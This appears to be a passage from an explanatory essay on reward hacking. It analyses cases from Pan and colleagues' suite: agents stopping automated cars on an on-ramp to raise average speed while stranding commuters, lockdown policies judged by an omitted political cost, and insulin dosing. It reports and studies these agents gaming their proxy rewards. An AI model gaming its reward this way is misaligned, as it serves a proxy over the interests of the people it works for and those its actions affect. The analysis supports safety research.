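A researcher who writes both rewards has the large advantage of knowing exactly how they differ. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that nobody observes the true objective when training a language model. Developers instead train on a proxy built from human ratings, other models' judgements or automatic checks. The survey defines the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given output. Language model developers can only estimate this gap, but Pan and colleagues could calculate the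 equivalent for every step of every run.

Some of the stipulated true rewards are easier to accept than others. Commute time is a fairly safe choice, since most drivers care more about when they arrive than about the average speed of everyone on the road. Political cost is more debatable. Someone who thinks a government should restrict early and accept the unpopularity could prefer the pandemic agent that the suite counts as misaligned. The weights are also open to question. Kompella and colleagues call the cost scale for their restriction levels arbitrary and say real policy makers would replace it with actual economic costs.

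Researchers have disagreed about which reward is the true one in the glucose task. Pan and colleagues treated health risk as the proxy and faulted it for leaving out cost. Laidlaw and colleagues reused the task with health risk as the true reward and trained the agent on a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin.

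## On-ramp blocking in the traffic simulator

Four of the suite's nine proxies are for traffic, and one of them led to the suite's clearest case of reward hacking. An automated car that is supposed to join a highway stops on the on-ramp and stays there, which raises the average speed of all the cars. The main reason is how the simulated drivers react to a car that merges in front of them.

### The simulator and its original purpose

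SUMO, short for Simulation of Urban MObility, simulates each vehicle on a road network individually, along with pedestrians, traffic lights and public transport. Flow connects SUMO to a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms. At each step, Flow reads the state of the traffic from SUMO, gives the agent its observations, converts the accelerations the agent chooses into speeds, and calculates the reward.

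Wu and colleagues built Flow to study "mixed autonomy", the long period in which automated cars will share the road with human drivers. Earlier research had mostly dealt with a single automated car, which hardly affects the traffic around it, or with roads where every car is automated. The mixed case is harder to analyse because human driving is difficult to describe mathematically and the automated cars observe and control only part of the traffic. It also matters for energy use, and Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that automated fleets could cut US fuel consumption by up to 40% or raise it by up to 100%.

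Wu and colleagues' main test recreates an experiment in which 22 people drove around a circular track 230 metres long. Waves of stopping and starting formed and travelled backwards through the traffic, even though nothing obstructed the road. In a later field test, one automated car damped such waves and cut fuel consumption by 40%. Wu and colleagues simulated 21 human drivers and one automated car, and rewarded the agent controlling the car for the average velocity of all the vehicles, with a penalty for acceleration. On a 260-metre track, the trained car brought the traffic close to 4.82 metres per second, the speed at which every simulated driver could keep moving steadily. One successful policy was a network with only two layers of three units.

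Average velocity is a good reward on this track. With one lane and no exits, no car can overtake or leave, so over a long run all 22 cars have the same average speed, and raising it shortens every car's lap time. A highway with an on-ramp is different because some cars can drive fast while others wait. Wu and colleagues note that the criteria for judging mixed traffic are less clear than those for a single automated car, which researchers can compare with a human driver. They list more realistic objectives as a topic for future work.

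Some of this research has since moved from simulators to real roads. Vinitsky, who worked on Flow, wrote a doctoral thesis describing a field deployment of a traffic-smoothing controller trained with reinforcement learning.

### How the simulated drivers respond to each other

The simulated human drivers in Flow follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, tested against data from German freeways. The model calculates a driver's acceleration from the driver's own speed, the gap to the car in front, and the difference between the two cars' speeds:

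dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ]

s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

The term 1 − (v/v₀)^δ describes driving on an empty road. A stationary car accelerates at its maximum rate, a, and the acceleration shrinks as the speed v approaches the driver's desired speed, v₀. The exponent δ sets how late the acceleration starts to shrink.

The part (s*/s)² describes braking for the car in front. Here s is the actual gap between the two cars and s* is the gap the driver wants. Braking becomes strong when the actual gap is much smaller than the desired one. The desired gap has three components:

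- s₀, the distance the driver keeps even in stationary traffic
- vT, the distance the car covers in T seconds, which gives the driver time to react
- v·Δv / (2√(ab)), an extra margin for closing in on a slower car, where Δv is the driver's speed minus that of the car in front and b is a comfortable rate of braking

Wu and colleagues set v₀ to 30 m/s, a to 1 m/s², b to 1.5 m/s², T to 1 second, s₀ to 2 metres and δ to 4. They also add random noise to the acceleration.

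Suppose a driver is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). On an empty road, the model gives an acceleration of 1 − (20/30)⁴, or about 0.8 m/s². With another car 50 metres ahead at the same speed, the desired gap is 22 metres and the driver still accelerates, at 0.6 m/s². If a car merges 50 metres ahead at 15 m/s, the desired gap grows to 63 metres and the driver brakes at 0.8 m/s². If the merging car is travelling at only 5 m/s, the desired gap is 144 metres and the driver brakes at about 7.5 m/s², which is an emergency stop. The next driver back then has to brake too, and the disturbance spreads along the highway.

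Treiber and colleagues reproduced the kinds of congestion they had seen on the freeways by varying only T, although the match was qualitative. They used more cautious values than Flow does, with a T of 1.6 seconds and an a of 0.73 m/s². Their model covers a single lane, so SUMO uses separate rules for changing lanes. The model also avoids collisions by design, so bad driving in the traffic task mostly delays people, whereas crashes were the main concern in the CARLA studies.

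### Merging and squeezing through a bottleneck

Pan and colleagues used two road layouts, a merge and a bottleneck, based on benchmarks by Vinitsky and colleagues. In the merge, cars from an on-ramp try to join a highway. According to Robohub's article on the benchmarks, the problem is that a car merging aggressively causes a shock wave that lowers the average speed. The bottleneck is a simplified version of the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland, where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. Pan and colleagues put one to four automated cars and 10 to 20 human drivers on it.

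The agent observes only the positions and speeds of its own cars and their immediate neighbours, but this limited view may not hurt its performance. On the circular track, Wu and colleagues' agent came close to the best possible speed with even less information: its own speed and the distance and relative speed of the car in front.

Pan and colleagues describe the traffic rewards in words but do not give the weights. The table gives the simplest formulas that fit their descriptions. C is the average commute time, A the amount of acceleration, N the number of lane changes and V the average velocity.

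| Reward | Simplest matching formula | Difference from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −C − wA − uN | None |
| Acceleration proxy | −C − w′A − uN | w′ is smaller than w |
| Lane-change proxy | −C − wA − u′N | u′ is smaller than u |
| Velocity proxy | V − wA − uN | Average velocity replaces commute time |
| Merge-area proxy | Vₘ − wA − uN | Vₘ is the average velocity near the merge only |

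The weight u must be above zero for the lane-change proxy, but it may be zero in the other three pairs.

Velocity is easier to record than commute time, and it lets the designer reward the agent at every step, whereas commute time is known only when the car arrives.

### What the larger networks learned to do

Pan and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour for the velocity proxy on the merge. Agents with small networks merge onto the highway and slow the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stop the automated cars so that they never merge. This pays off as follows:

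1. An automated car on the ramp approaches the highway. If it merges, the drivers behind it will brake, and so will the drivers behind them.
2. The agent stops the car before it merges. Nobody on the highway has to make room for it, so the highway cars keep their speed.
3. The average velocity now includes a speed of zero for each stopped car and a higher speed for each car on the highway. The highway cars greatly outnumber the others, so the average rises.
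4. Every further second on the ramp adds a second to the commute of the people in the stopped car. Their commute keeps growing for as long as the agent holds them there, and only the end of the simulation puts a limit on it.

The agent does not need to control many cars to do this. If the ramp has a single lane, one stopped car blocks every human driver behind it.

It is less clear why only the larger networks did this. Even a tiny network can represent a policy of stopping for good, since it only has to output a brake command whatever its input. The acceptable policy that Pan and colleagues chose as a reference for this proxy had a single layer of four units, and a network of that size could have blocked the ramp too. The larger networks were therefore probably better at finding the blocking policy during training.

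The driver model suggests one reason why the policy might be hard to find. In the example above, a car that merged at 15 m/s caused gentle braking, but one that merged at 5 m/s caused an emergency stop. An agent that normally merges would therefore disturb the highway more if it tried approaching a little more slowly, and its reward would probably fall. The reward rises only when the car stops merging altogether. This would also help explain why the behaviour switched suddenly from merging to waiting, though Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

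### The arithmetic of blocking

This invented example shows how one decision can improve the velocity proxy and worsen the commute. Eighteen cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all the cars drive at 24 m/s. If the ramp cars stay put, the highway cars drive at 30 m/s. Each trip is 1 km long, and the simulation records a trip time of 300 seconds for any car that has not arrived by then.

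| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 18 highway cars | 24 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 24 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Average speed** | **24 m/s** | **27 m/s** |
| Commute of the highway cars | 41.7 s | 33.3 s |
| Commute of the ramp cars | 41.7 s | 300 s |
| **Average commute** | **41.7 s** | **60 s** |

Blocking the on-ramp raises the average speed by 12.5%, but it also raises the average commute time by 44%. Both can rise because commute time is distance divided by speed. A car that slows from 24 m/s to zero lowers the sum of speeds by only 24 m/s, but its commute time grows without limit. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that, of the environments they tested, only this one had negatively correlated proxy and true rewards.

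The result depends on how many of the cars are on the ramp. Let r be the ramp's share of all cars, v_merge the speed of all cars when the ramp cars merge, and v_free the speed of the highway cars when they do not. The average speed with blocking is

(1 − r) · v_free + r · 0

Blocking raises the proxy when this is greater than v_merge, that is, when

r < 1 − v_merge / v_free

In the example, the limit is 1 − 24/30, or 20%. Only 10% of the cars are on the ramp, so blocking it increases the agent's reward. Blocking would no longer help if at least four of the 20 cars were on the ramp. The limit is higher when merging slows traffic more. If merging slowed everyone to 15 m/s, an agent could gain reward by blocking the ramp even with 45% of the cars on it.

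A similar calculation shows when blocking harms the average commute. It does so when

(1 − r) · 33.3 + r · 300 > 41.7

which means that r has to be above about 3.1%. Between 3.1% and 20%, blocking raises the proxy and worsens the average commute, so it is reward hacking. Below 3.1%, it improves both. With one car stranded among 40, for example, the average commute is 40 seconds, compared with 41.7 if the car merges. Few people would call that a good way to run a highway, even though the average is better.

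This oddity comes partly from the time limit. If the simulation ran for an hour instead of 300 seconds, the threshold would fall from 3.1% to about 0.2%. But some of the problem would remain with any time limit, because an average is the same whether many people lose a second each or one person loses all of those seconds. Even an agent trained on average commute time could therefore have a reason to strand someone.

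The example also leaves out acceleration. Blocking the ramp probably reduces acceleration, since highway drivers no longer brake for merging cars and then speed up again. If the true reward gave acceleration a large enough weight, blocking would raise the true reward too. Pan and colleagues found that the true reward fell, so the weight they used was evidently not that large.

### Cars that never enter the simulation

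If new cars kept arriving, the share of cars on the ramp would soon rise above 10%. As the queue grew, the average would include more stopped cars, and blocking might eventually stop increasing the reward. But a simulated ramp can hold only a limited number of cars. Suppose the ramp in the example holds four. Once it is full, 18 cars at 30 m/s and four at zero average 24.5 m/s, which is still above 24. If the ramp held five, the average would fall to 23.5 m/s and blocking would no longer increase the reward.

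Once the ramp is full, arriving cars cannot enter the simulated road, so the proxy, an average over the cars on the road, leaves out their passengers' wait. A shorter ramp holds fewer cars, so blocking it scores better on the proxy, although just as many people are trying to get onto the highway.

Average speed is a flawed measure in simulated networks that vehicles enter and leave during a run, such as a road with an on-ramp. *Cooperative Cruising* (2024), which trains a system for reducing congestion at bottlenecks, credits Cui and colleagues with identifying the flaw in 2021. It still uses average speed but introduces a more realistic way to estimate it. The circular track does not have this problem, because the same 22 cars stay on it throughout.

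### Why measuring only near the merge makes blocking easier

Pan and colleagues do not describe what the agents did under the merge-area proxy, but the same arithmetic suggests that blocking would be even more rewarding. If the agent stops the cars far enough back on the ramp, they are outside the area where the proxy measures speed, so the average contains no zeros. In the invented example, it would rise from 24 to 30 m/s instead of to 27. Blocking would increase the reward whenever it made the highway faster, however many cars were waiting. But if the measured area included the stopped cars and little of the highway, those cars would make up a larger share of the average and blocking would be less rewarding.

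Pan and colleagues judged 9 of 16 policies trained on the merge-area proxy to be problematic, compared with 7 of 23 for the velocity proxy. This is a little evidence that the narrower area makes things worse. But the comparison is loose, because one of the researchers labelled the policies by how their true reward compared with that of other policies, and the counts leave out policies that were hard to judge.

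### Why underpricing lane changes did harm and underpricing acceleration did not

The lane-change proxy keeps commute time in the reward, so an agent has no reason to leave cars on the ramp. It can instead increase its reward by causing more lane changes, if they shorten commutes or reduce acceleration.

The lane-change proxy probably belongs to the bottleneck, where lanes end and drivers have to move over. Since the agent only sets its cars' acceleration, it presumably influences lane changes indirectly, for example by driving slowly in one lane so that the drivers behind move to another. If this spreads the cars more evenly before the road narrows, some of them get through sooner. The time saved could outweigh the proxy's small penalty for lane changes, while the true reward would penalize the same lane changes in full. Pan and colleagues do not say what the cars did under this proxy, so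 this is only a plausible explanation.

A car that accelerates harder in dense traffic soon reaches the car in front and has to brake, so it uses more acceleration without arriving much earlier. Smooth driving can even be faster. On the circular track, traffic reached its steady 4.82 m/s when the stop-and-go waves disappeared, which also removed most of the acceleration. When the same behaviour is best for both commute time and acceleration, changing their relative weights makes little difference.

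This explanation fits Pan and colleagues' report that the true reward did not fall under the acceleration proxy as the networks grew. That result does not show that the proxy produced good driving, however. Pan and colleagues also labelled two sets of traffic policies trained on misweighted proxies, one for each road layout, and found most of the policies in both sets problematic (7 of 10 for the merge and 9 of 12 for the bottleneck). One of the two sets is presumably for the acceleration proxy. Both results can be right, because the first is about the trend with network size, while the labels apply to individual policies. Policies of every size might have done poorly, or their quality might have varied for reasons unrelated to size.

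### When it helps to stop near a merge

Stopping near a merge can improve traffic flow, so it is not always a sign of reward hacking. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained automated cars on a highway bottleneck. With fewer than 2,200 vehicles arriving per hour, traffic behaved much as it did without the trained policy. In heavier traffic, the automated cars learned to stop near the merge point and let a group of cars from the other lane through. The lanes therefore took turns less often, and more vehicles got through the bottleneck.

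Traffic engineers do something similar with ramp meters, signals that hold cars on an on-ramp and release them gradually. In both cases, the stopped cars lose some time but then continue, whereas in Pan and colleagues' simulation they stay stopped. Someone who watched either road for a few seconds would see a stationary car beside moving traffic and could not tell whether the policy was good or bad.

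One way to distinguish merging from blocking is to count the vehicles that get through, which is the objective in the original bottleneck benchmark, according to Robohub's article. In the invented example, all 20 cars complete their trips if the ramp cars merge, but only 18 do if the ramp stays blocked, so merging correctly scores higher. The count can still fail on a busier road, where the highway alone may have enough cars to fill the bottleneck. An agent can then keep the ramp closed indefinitely without reducing the number that get through. Average commute time would include the wait on the ramp, as long as the simulator also counted people who had not yet arrived.

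## Lockdown decisions scored without their political cost

The suite's pandemic task produced a result that is harder to judge than an agent blocking an on-ramp, which few people would defend. An agent acting as a government imposed restrictions before much illness was visible, and ended up with low intensive-care use and light restrictions on average. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes a political cost that the agent's proxy reward left out.

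### A simulated town of 1,000 people

Kompella and colleagues, a group of epidemiologists and AI researchers, several of them at Sony AI, built PandemicSimulator in 2020, when governments were deciding which businesses and schools to close and for how long. They wanted to train an agent to make these decisions and knew of no epidemic simulator detailed enough for that. Many epidemic models treat everyone in the same state of health as identical and only track how many people move from one state to the next. PandemicSimulator follows each person, so closing schools, for example, changes who meets whom.

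The standard town has 1,000 people, 300 homes, five offices, one school, a few shops and hair salons, and a hospital with room for ten patients. Children go to school five days a week, adults go to work, and everyone except the children shops weekly and gets a monthly haircut. Each type of place has its own contact rates, which determine how many of the others there a person meets each hour.

Each contact with an infected person carries a risk of infection that averages 3%. To find someone's risk for the day, the program multiplies together the chances of escaping infection at each contact and subtracts the result from 1. Ten infected contacts give

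1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26

In the simulator, masks multiply the risk per contact by 0.6 and better hygiene multiplies it by 0.8. If both apply and social distancing halves the number of contacts, the daily risk falls from 26% to

1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.6 × 0.8)⁵ = 0.07

The illness follows a version of the SEIR model (susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered). Exposed people have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. Kompella and colleagues divide the infected group further, because some people never have symptoms, some need a hospital and some die. On average, people spend 2.9 days exposed, then 2.3 days infected without symptoms. Those who need a hospital go about six days after their symptoms start. Hospital admissions therefore lag about 11 days behind infections, and a new restriction does little to reduce them for the first week or more.

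### What the government can see

The agent plays the government. Besides each day's test results, it sees the number of people in hospital and the current level of restrictions.

Testing detects only some infections. Each day the government tests everyone who is critically ill, 30% of people with symptoms and 2% of those without. About 43% of infected people never develop symptoms, so the virus can spread widely before many tests come back positive. When Kompella and colleagues ran the simulator without restrictions, everyone caught the virus and infections peaked around day 25. The government's figures were too low throughout and lagged behind the true ones.

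The team later published an extended version of the study, *Agent-Based Markov Modeling for Improved COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*. According to Sony AI's *The challenge to create a Pandemic Simulator*, the team also used the simulator to test a statistical model that uses tests and contact tracing to estimate who is most likely to be infected.

### The original reward

Kompella and colleagues calculated the agent's reward for each day as

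r = −0.4 · max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 · (L/4)^1.5 − 0.02 · |ΔL|

where n is the number of critically ill people, C is the hospital's capacity, L is the level of restrictions from 0 to 4, and ΔL is the change in level since the previous day.

The health term is zero until the hospital is full. If the capacity is ten, each patient beyond that lowers the reward by 0.04 a day. Infections and deaths have no separate terms. A day at the strictest lockdown level lowers the reward by 0.1, the same as 2.5 patients over capacity.

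Each level in the table keeps the rules of the levels before it, with tighter limits on gatherings.

| Level | New rules | Reduction in contact rates | Economic cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0 |
| 1 | Sick people stay home, better hygiene, gatherings of up to 50 | None | 0.0125 |
| 2 | Masks, gatherings of up to 25, no school or hair salons | 30% | 0.035 |
| 3 | No gatherings | 50% | 0.065 |
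| 4 | No office work or non-food shopping | 70% | 0.1 |

The exponent of 1.5 makes each step up add a larger penalty than the one before. High-risk people have lower limits on gatherings at levels 1 and 2.

### Government strategies used for comparison

Kompella and colleagues compared their agent with five fixed strategies. Three of them move straight to level 4 once ten people are infected and stay there for 30 days. They differ in how they reopen:

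- All at once
- Gradually, with five days at each intermediate level
- More gradually, with ten days at each intermediate level

The other two strategies approximate what Sweden and Italy did early in the pandemic. Sweden's has only two levels and few restrictions, while Italy's has five levels and is much stricter.

Of the five strategies, the slowest reopening led to the fewest deaths. An agent trained on the original reward did better than that strategy on every measure Kompella and colleagues reported. The agent also did well in a town of 10,000 people, although it had trained in the smaller one. Laidlaw and colleagues later trained their base policy for this task to imitate a mixture of such strategies.

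### How closely the town matches a real epidemic

Pan and colleagues say the population and infection dynamics are based on data from Austin, Texas. In the settings Kompella and colleagues published, only the length of hospital stays and the time from admission to death come from Austin. The age distribution is that of the United States, and the number of hospital beds follows French Red Cross guidance. Pan and colleagues may have changed some of these settings.

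Kompella and colleagues roughly fitted the infection risk per contact to data from Sweden. They chose Sweden because it had the fewest restrictions in the first wave, so the virus spread more naturally there than elsewhere. They tried average risks from 1% to 3% and chose 3%, which made deaths peak after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden. They didn't try values above 3%, which might have fitted better. The contact and testing rates are the researchers' best guesses.

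*Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic* (2025) lists the simulator among many whose developers did not validate them against the observed course of an epidemic. Kompella and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn that anyone using the simulator for real decisions would first have to calibrate it to the relevant community. The simulator's results are therefore weak evidence about when a real city should lock down, but they can still show how an agent's behaviour changes when the reward changes.

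### Adding a political cost

Pan and colleagues describe their true reward in words, with no weights and no formula for political cost. The simplest formula that fits their description is

true reward = −αH − βS − κP

where H is harm to health, S is the severity of restrictions, P is the political cost, and α, β and κ are weights. In one experiment, H is the number of infections. That would differ from the original reward, which counts only critical cases beyond the hospital's capacity.

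Pan and colleagues say that restrictions imposed "without clear signs of infection" could provoke public unrest. P should therefore be high when restrictions are strict but few people are visibly ill.

One of Pan and colleagues' two pandemic proxies makes α too small, but the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. They do not explain why. One possible reason is that an uncontrolled epidemic lowers the reward so much that restrictions are worthwhile even with a much smaller weight. Under the original reward, 30 critically ill people in a town with ten hospital beds would lower the reward by 0.8 a day. With a quarter of the weight, they would still lower it by 0.2, twice the penalty for the strictest lockdown. An agent trained on the weaker penalty would still have good reason to impose restrictions, although it might tolerate a slightly overfull hospital.

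The other proxy sets κ to zero, and under it the true reward fell sharply once the networks reached a certain size.

Political cost is easy to leave out of a lockdown reward. The original reward has no term for it, although the small penalty for changing the lockdown level might discourage some unpopular reversals. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) gives an example of features that language models might propose for such a reward. The example includes the share of people in critical condition, the severity of restrictions and hospital capacity, but nothing about politics.

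### What the larger networks did

With the proxy that ignores political cost, agents with larger networks tightened restrictions much sooner than agents with smaller ones. They imposed their strictest restrictions while intensive-care use was still low. Because they had slowed the epidemic early, they could then keep both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average.

Pan and colleagues do not explain why only the larger networks did this. Acting early requires the agent to recognise an outbreak from a few positive tests, which may be hard for a small network. It also means accepting a lower reward now for a higher one weeks later, so an agent could easily miss the benefit during training. Pan and colleagues also found that more testing slightly lowered the true reward, which fits the idea that agents act earlier when they can detect an outbreak sooner.

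### Early and late restriction, day by day

An invented example shows why acting early scores better under a reward with no political term. It uses the original reward because Pan and colleagues do not give their weights. Two towns of 1,000 people face the same outbreak for 40 days. One government goes to level 4 immediately and drops to level 1 after ten days. The other does nothing for ten days and then stays at level 4. For simplicity, the example lets governments jump between levels and omits the small penalty for changing level.

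| | Early restriction | Late restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | Level 4, 1 critical patient | Level 0, 1 critical patient |
| Reward per day | −0.1 | 0 |
| Days 11–20 | Level 1, 2 critical patients | Level 4, 15 critical patients |
| Reward per day | −0.0125 | −0.3 |
| Days 21–40 | Level 1, 2 critical patients | Level 4, 8 critical patients |
| Reward per day | −0.0125 | −0.1 |
| **Total reward** | **−1.4** | **−5.0** |
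| **Average level** | **1.75** | **3** |

For the first ten days, the early government has the lower reward because it has closed offices and shops while each town's hospital has only one critical patient. By day 11, the late government's hospital is full. Tightening the rules then can do little for people about to become critically ill, because admissions lag behind infections by about 11 days. Over the whole period, the early government has fewer patients and lighter restrictions, so it scores better on both parts of the reward.

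Now suppose that the true reward also subtracts κ for every day at level 3 or 4 with fewer than three critical patients. The early government pays this political cost on ten days and the late one never does. Late restriction has the higher true reward when

−5 > −1.375 − 10κ

which means that κ must be greater than about 0.36. That is more than three times the economic cost of a day at the strictest level. If the late government had managed to avoid overfilling its hospital, its total would have been −3 and the threshold would have been about 0.16.

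Raising κ from 0.3 to 0.4 does not change the epidemic in either town, but the early policy goes from being the better one by the true reward to counting as reward hacking. Pan and colleagues' political cost was evidently large enough to outweigh the benefits of acting early, but without the weights a reader cannot tell whether that cost was reasonable.

### Whether acting early was a mistake

A true reward can reasonably include political cost, because a government depends on people's cooperation and may lose it by closing offices when nobody seems to be ill. People might ignore the rules or force the government to reopen too soon. An agent whose reward omits this cost has no reason to avoid it.

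However, the simulator does not include these consequences. In the published settings, each person has a 99% chance of obeying the rules in any given hour, and Kompella and colleagues describe nothing that lowers this chance when the public is angry. Early restrictions therefore keep working, no matter how unpopular they would be. If resentment did reduce compliance, infections would rise, and even a reward without a political term would reflect some of the harm.

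There is also a good public-health argument for what the larger networks did. Kompella and colleagues write that the ideal response to a new disease is to stop all non-essential contact and quarantine infected people until the last one recovers, and that a government can do this cheaply only for a brief period. An agent that restricts early and relaxes later follows much the same logic.

Low intensive-care use is also weak evidence that restrictions are unnecessary, since patients may not have reached the hospital yet or the restrictions may have worked. A political cost that depends on visible illness would penalise a government that prevented an outbreak as much as one that locked down for no reason. It might also penalise three of the strategies that Kompella and colleagues used for comparison, because these go to level 4 when ten people are infected and most infected people in the simulator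 never need a hospital.

The political term may also double-count some of the harm, since the economic term already penalises every day of restrictions. Knox and colleagues warned about such overlaps in their checks for driving rewards. The overlap is only partial here, because people may mind a restriction more when they see no reason for it.

On-ramp blocking is a clearer case of harm than the pandemic policy. Drivers are stuck on the ramp in the simulator, and their commute gets longer whatever weights the researchers choose. In the pandemic task, intensive-care use and average restrictions both stayed low, and the case against the policy rests on the political term. The result is good evidence that an agent will sacrifice something its reward leaves out, but weak evidence that this agent governed badly. Pan and colleagues judged 6 of 13 policies trained on this proxy to be problematic,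 but they based those labels on the same true reward, so the labels aren't independent evidence of harm.

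## Insulin dosing scored by health risk in place of cost

In the suite's glucose task, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy reward measures the patient's health, and the true reward measures the cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks lowered the health risk but gave more insulin, which cost more than the emergencies it prevented. Many people would want an insulin pump to behave this way, so whether this counts as reward hacking depends even more on the choice of true reward than in the pandemic task.

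### Controlling type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues take glucose out of the blood. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* puts their number at about 9.5 million worldwide in 2025. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much pushes it low, which can cause a coma or death much sooner. Many patients wear a sensor that reads their glucose every five minutes and a pump that delivers insulin under the skin. An "artificial pancreas" connects the two with a program that sets the dose. The commercial systems available in 2020 still required patients to announce their meals, because a program that responds only after glucose rises is often too late.

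### The simulated patient

The task runs on the UVA/Padova simulator, named after the universities of Virginia and Padua. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe a body made up of compartments, which are pools of glucose or insulin with flows between them. Apart from a later addition for the hormone glucagon, their equations track 13 quantities:

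| Part of the model | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Meals | Two stages in the stomach, one in the gut |
| Glucose | In the blood and fast-exchanging tissues, in slower tissues, under the skin |
| Insulin | Two stages under the skin, one in the liver, one in the blood |
| Delayed effects of insulin | One on the tissues, two on the liver |

Two equations describe most of what happens to glucose:

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

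dGt/dt = −Uid + k₁Gp − k₂Gt

Gp is the glucose in the blood and Gt is the glucose in the slower tissues. The liver adds glucose at the rate EGP, and meals add it at the rate Ra. The brain and red blood cells use a constant amount, Uii, with or without insulin. The kidneys remove some glucose (E) when the blood level is high. The constants k₁ and k₂ govern the exchange between the two pools. Muscle and other tissues use the amount Uid with insulin's help.

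Insulin increases Uid and reduces EGP, but both effects lag behind the dose. Insulin from a pump also has to travel from under the skin into the blood. An agent that gives too much insulin cannot take it back, and because of these delays the patient's glucose may keep falling for some time after the agent stops.

A virtual patient is a set of values for the model's parameters, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver. The full simulator has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. For the 2008 version, the developers lacked good data on how these parameters vary among people with type 1 diabetes, so they started with values from adults without diabetes, kept the variation between individuals and shifted some of the averages.

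### What the regulator accepted

The US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of artificial-pancreas programs. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that the agency allowed a clinical trial that April based on simulations alone. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, nobody has since used animal experiments to design such programs.

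The FDA's acceptance is narrower than the phrase "FDA-approved simulator" suggests. Kovatchev and colleagues warn that a program that does well in simulation may still fail in people, and that simulation cannot replace clinical trials. Dalla Man and colleagues add that the developers validated the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single meal only, and the FDA accepted them only for that use. Simulating several meals is possible but unrealistic, because the simulated patient's parameters stay fixed, while a real person's sensitivity to insulin changes over the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that in the older versions the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* (Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues, 2018) presented a version that varies insulin sensitivity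 within the day.

The agents in the suite dose their patients through many meals, which goes beyond what the regulator accepted. This weakens any claim about how much insulin a real patient would receive, but it matters less when comparing a small network with a large one, since both treat the same simplified patients.

### A dose every five minutes

Fox and colleagues turned the simulator into a reinforcement-learning task, using an open-source copy with 30 of the virtual patients. According to *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, one reason to prefer such a copy is that the proprietary simulator only accepts programs built inside Matlab's Simulink software.

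Before each dose, the agent receives 48 noisy sensor readings and 48 insulin doses from the previous four hours. It does not receive the simulator's 13 quantities. It also gets no information about meals, so it has to infer from rising glucose that the patient has eaten. Each day the patient has a 95% chance of eating each of breakfast, lunch and dinner and a 30% chance of eating each of three snacks, all with random times and sizes.

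Fox and colleagues also limited the agent's actions. They capped each dose at roughly what the patient would take for a normal meal, and they mapped half of the network's output range to no insulin. When they removed that mapping for one child, the share of ten-day runs that ended in a catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL) rose from 0% to 6.6%.

The simulator that Fox and colleagues used appears to be the 2008 version, because they give its state as 13 numbers, too few to include glucagon. Pan and colleagues cite the paper on the 2013 version, in which insulin acts more strongly as glucose falls and the body releases glucagon, which makes the liver produce more glucose. These changes have opposing effects on low glucose, so it is hard to say which version would produce more emergencies. Fox and colleagues also point out that their simulated patients, unlike real ones, never eat something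 sugary when they feel their glucose dropping.

### The risk function

The agent's reward at each step is minus the patient's risk:

risk(b) = 10 · [3.5506 · ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

where b is blood glucose in mg/dL. At 70 mg/dL, where low glucose begins, ln b is 4.248. Raising that to the power 0.8353 gives 3.348, which is 0.445 below 3.7932. Multiplying by 3.5506 gives 1.581, and ten times its square is 25.

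Fox and colleagues print the formula differently, with a first constant of 3.35506 that multiplies only the logarithm term. That version gives a risk of about 550 at 70 mg/dL, although they state that it should be 25. The form above gives 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, as they intended, so theirs is probably a misprint.

Pan and colleagues cite an earlier risk function, which Kovatchev and others published in 2000:

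risk(b) = 10 · [1.509 · ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

Fox and colleagues use a variant from Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*. Since Pan and colleagues built on Fox and colleagues' task, their agents probably trained on the variant too. The two functions give noticeably different scores:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Earlier function | Variant |
|---|---|---|
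| 50 (dangerously low) | 22.5 | 56.3 |
| 70 (lower limit of normal) | 7.8 | 25.0 |
| 110 (normal) | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| 140 (normal) | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 180 (upper limit of normal) | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 280 (high) | 29.3 | 25.0 |

Both functions treat a small drop in glucose as worse than an equal rise. Patek, Breton and colleagues explain that a level 40 mg/dL below 110 carries a significant risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose), while a level 40 above it causes no major concern. The variant makes the difference much larger, giving a value of 25 at 70 mg/dL and only 0.3 at 150.

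The variant also raises the ideal glucose level from about 112 mg/dL to about 139, so an agent trained on it should let glucose run a little higher, which takes less insulin. Pan and colleagues' agents might therefore have used even more insulin if they had trained on the cited function.

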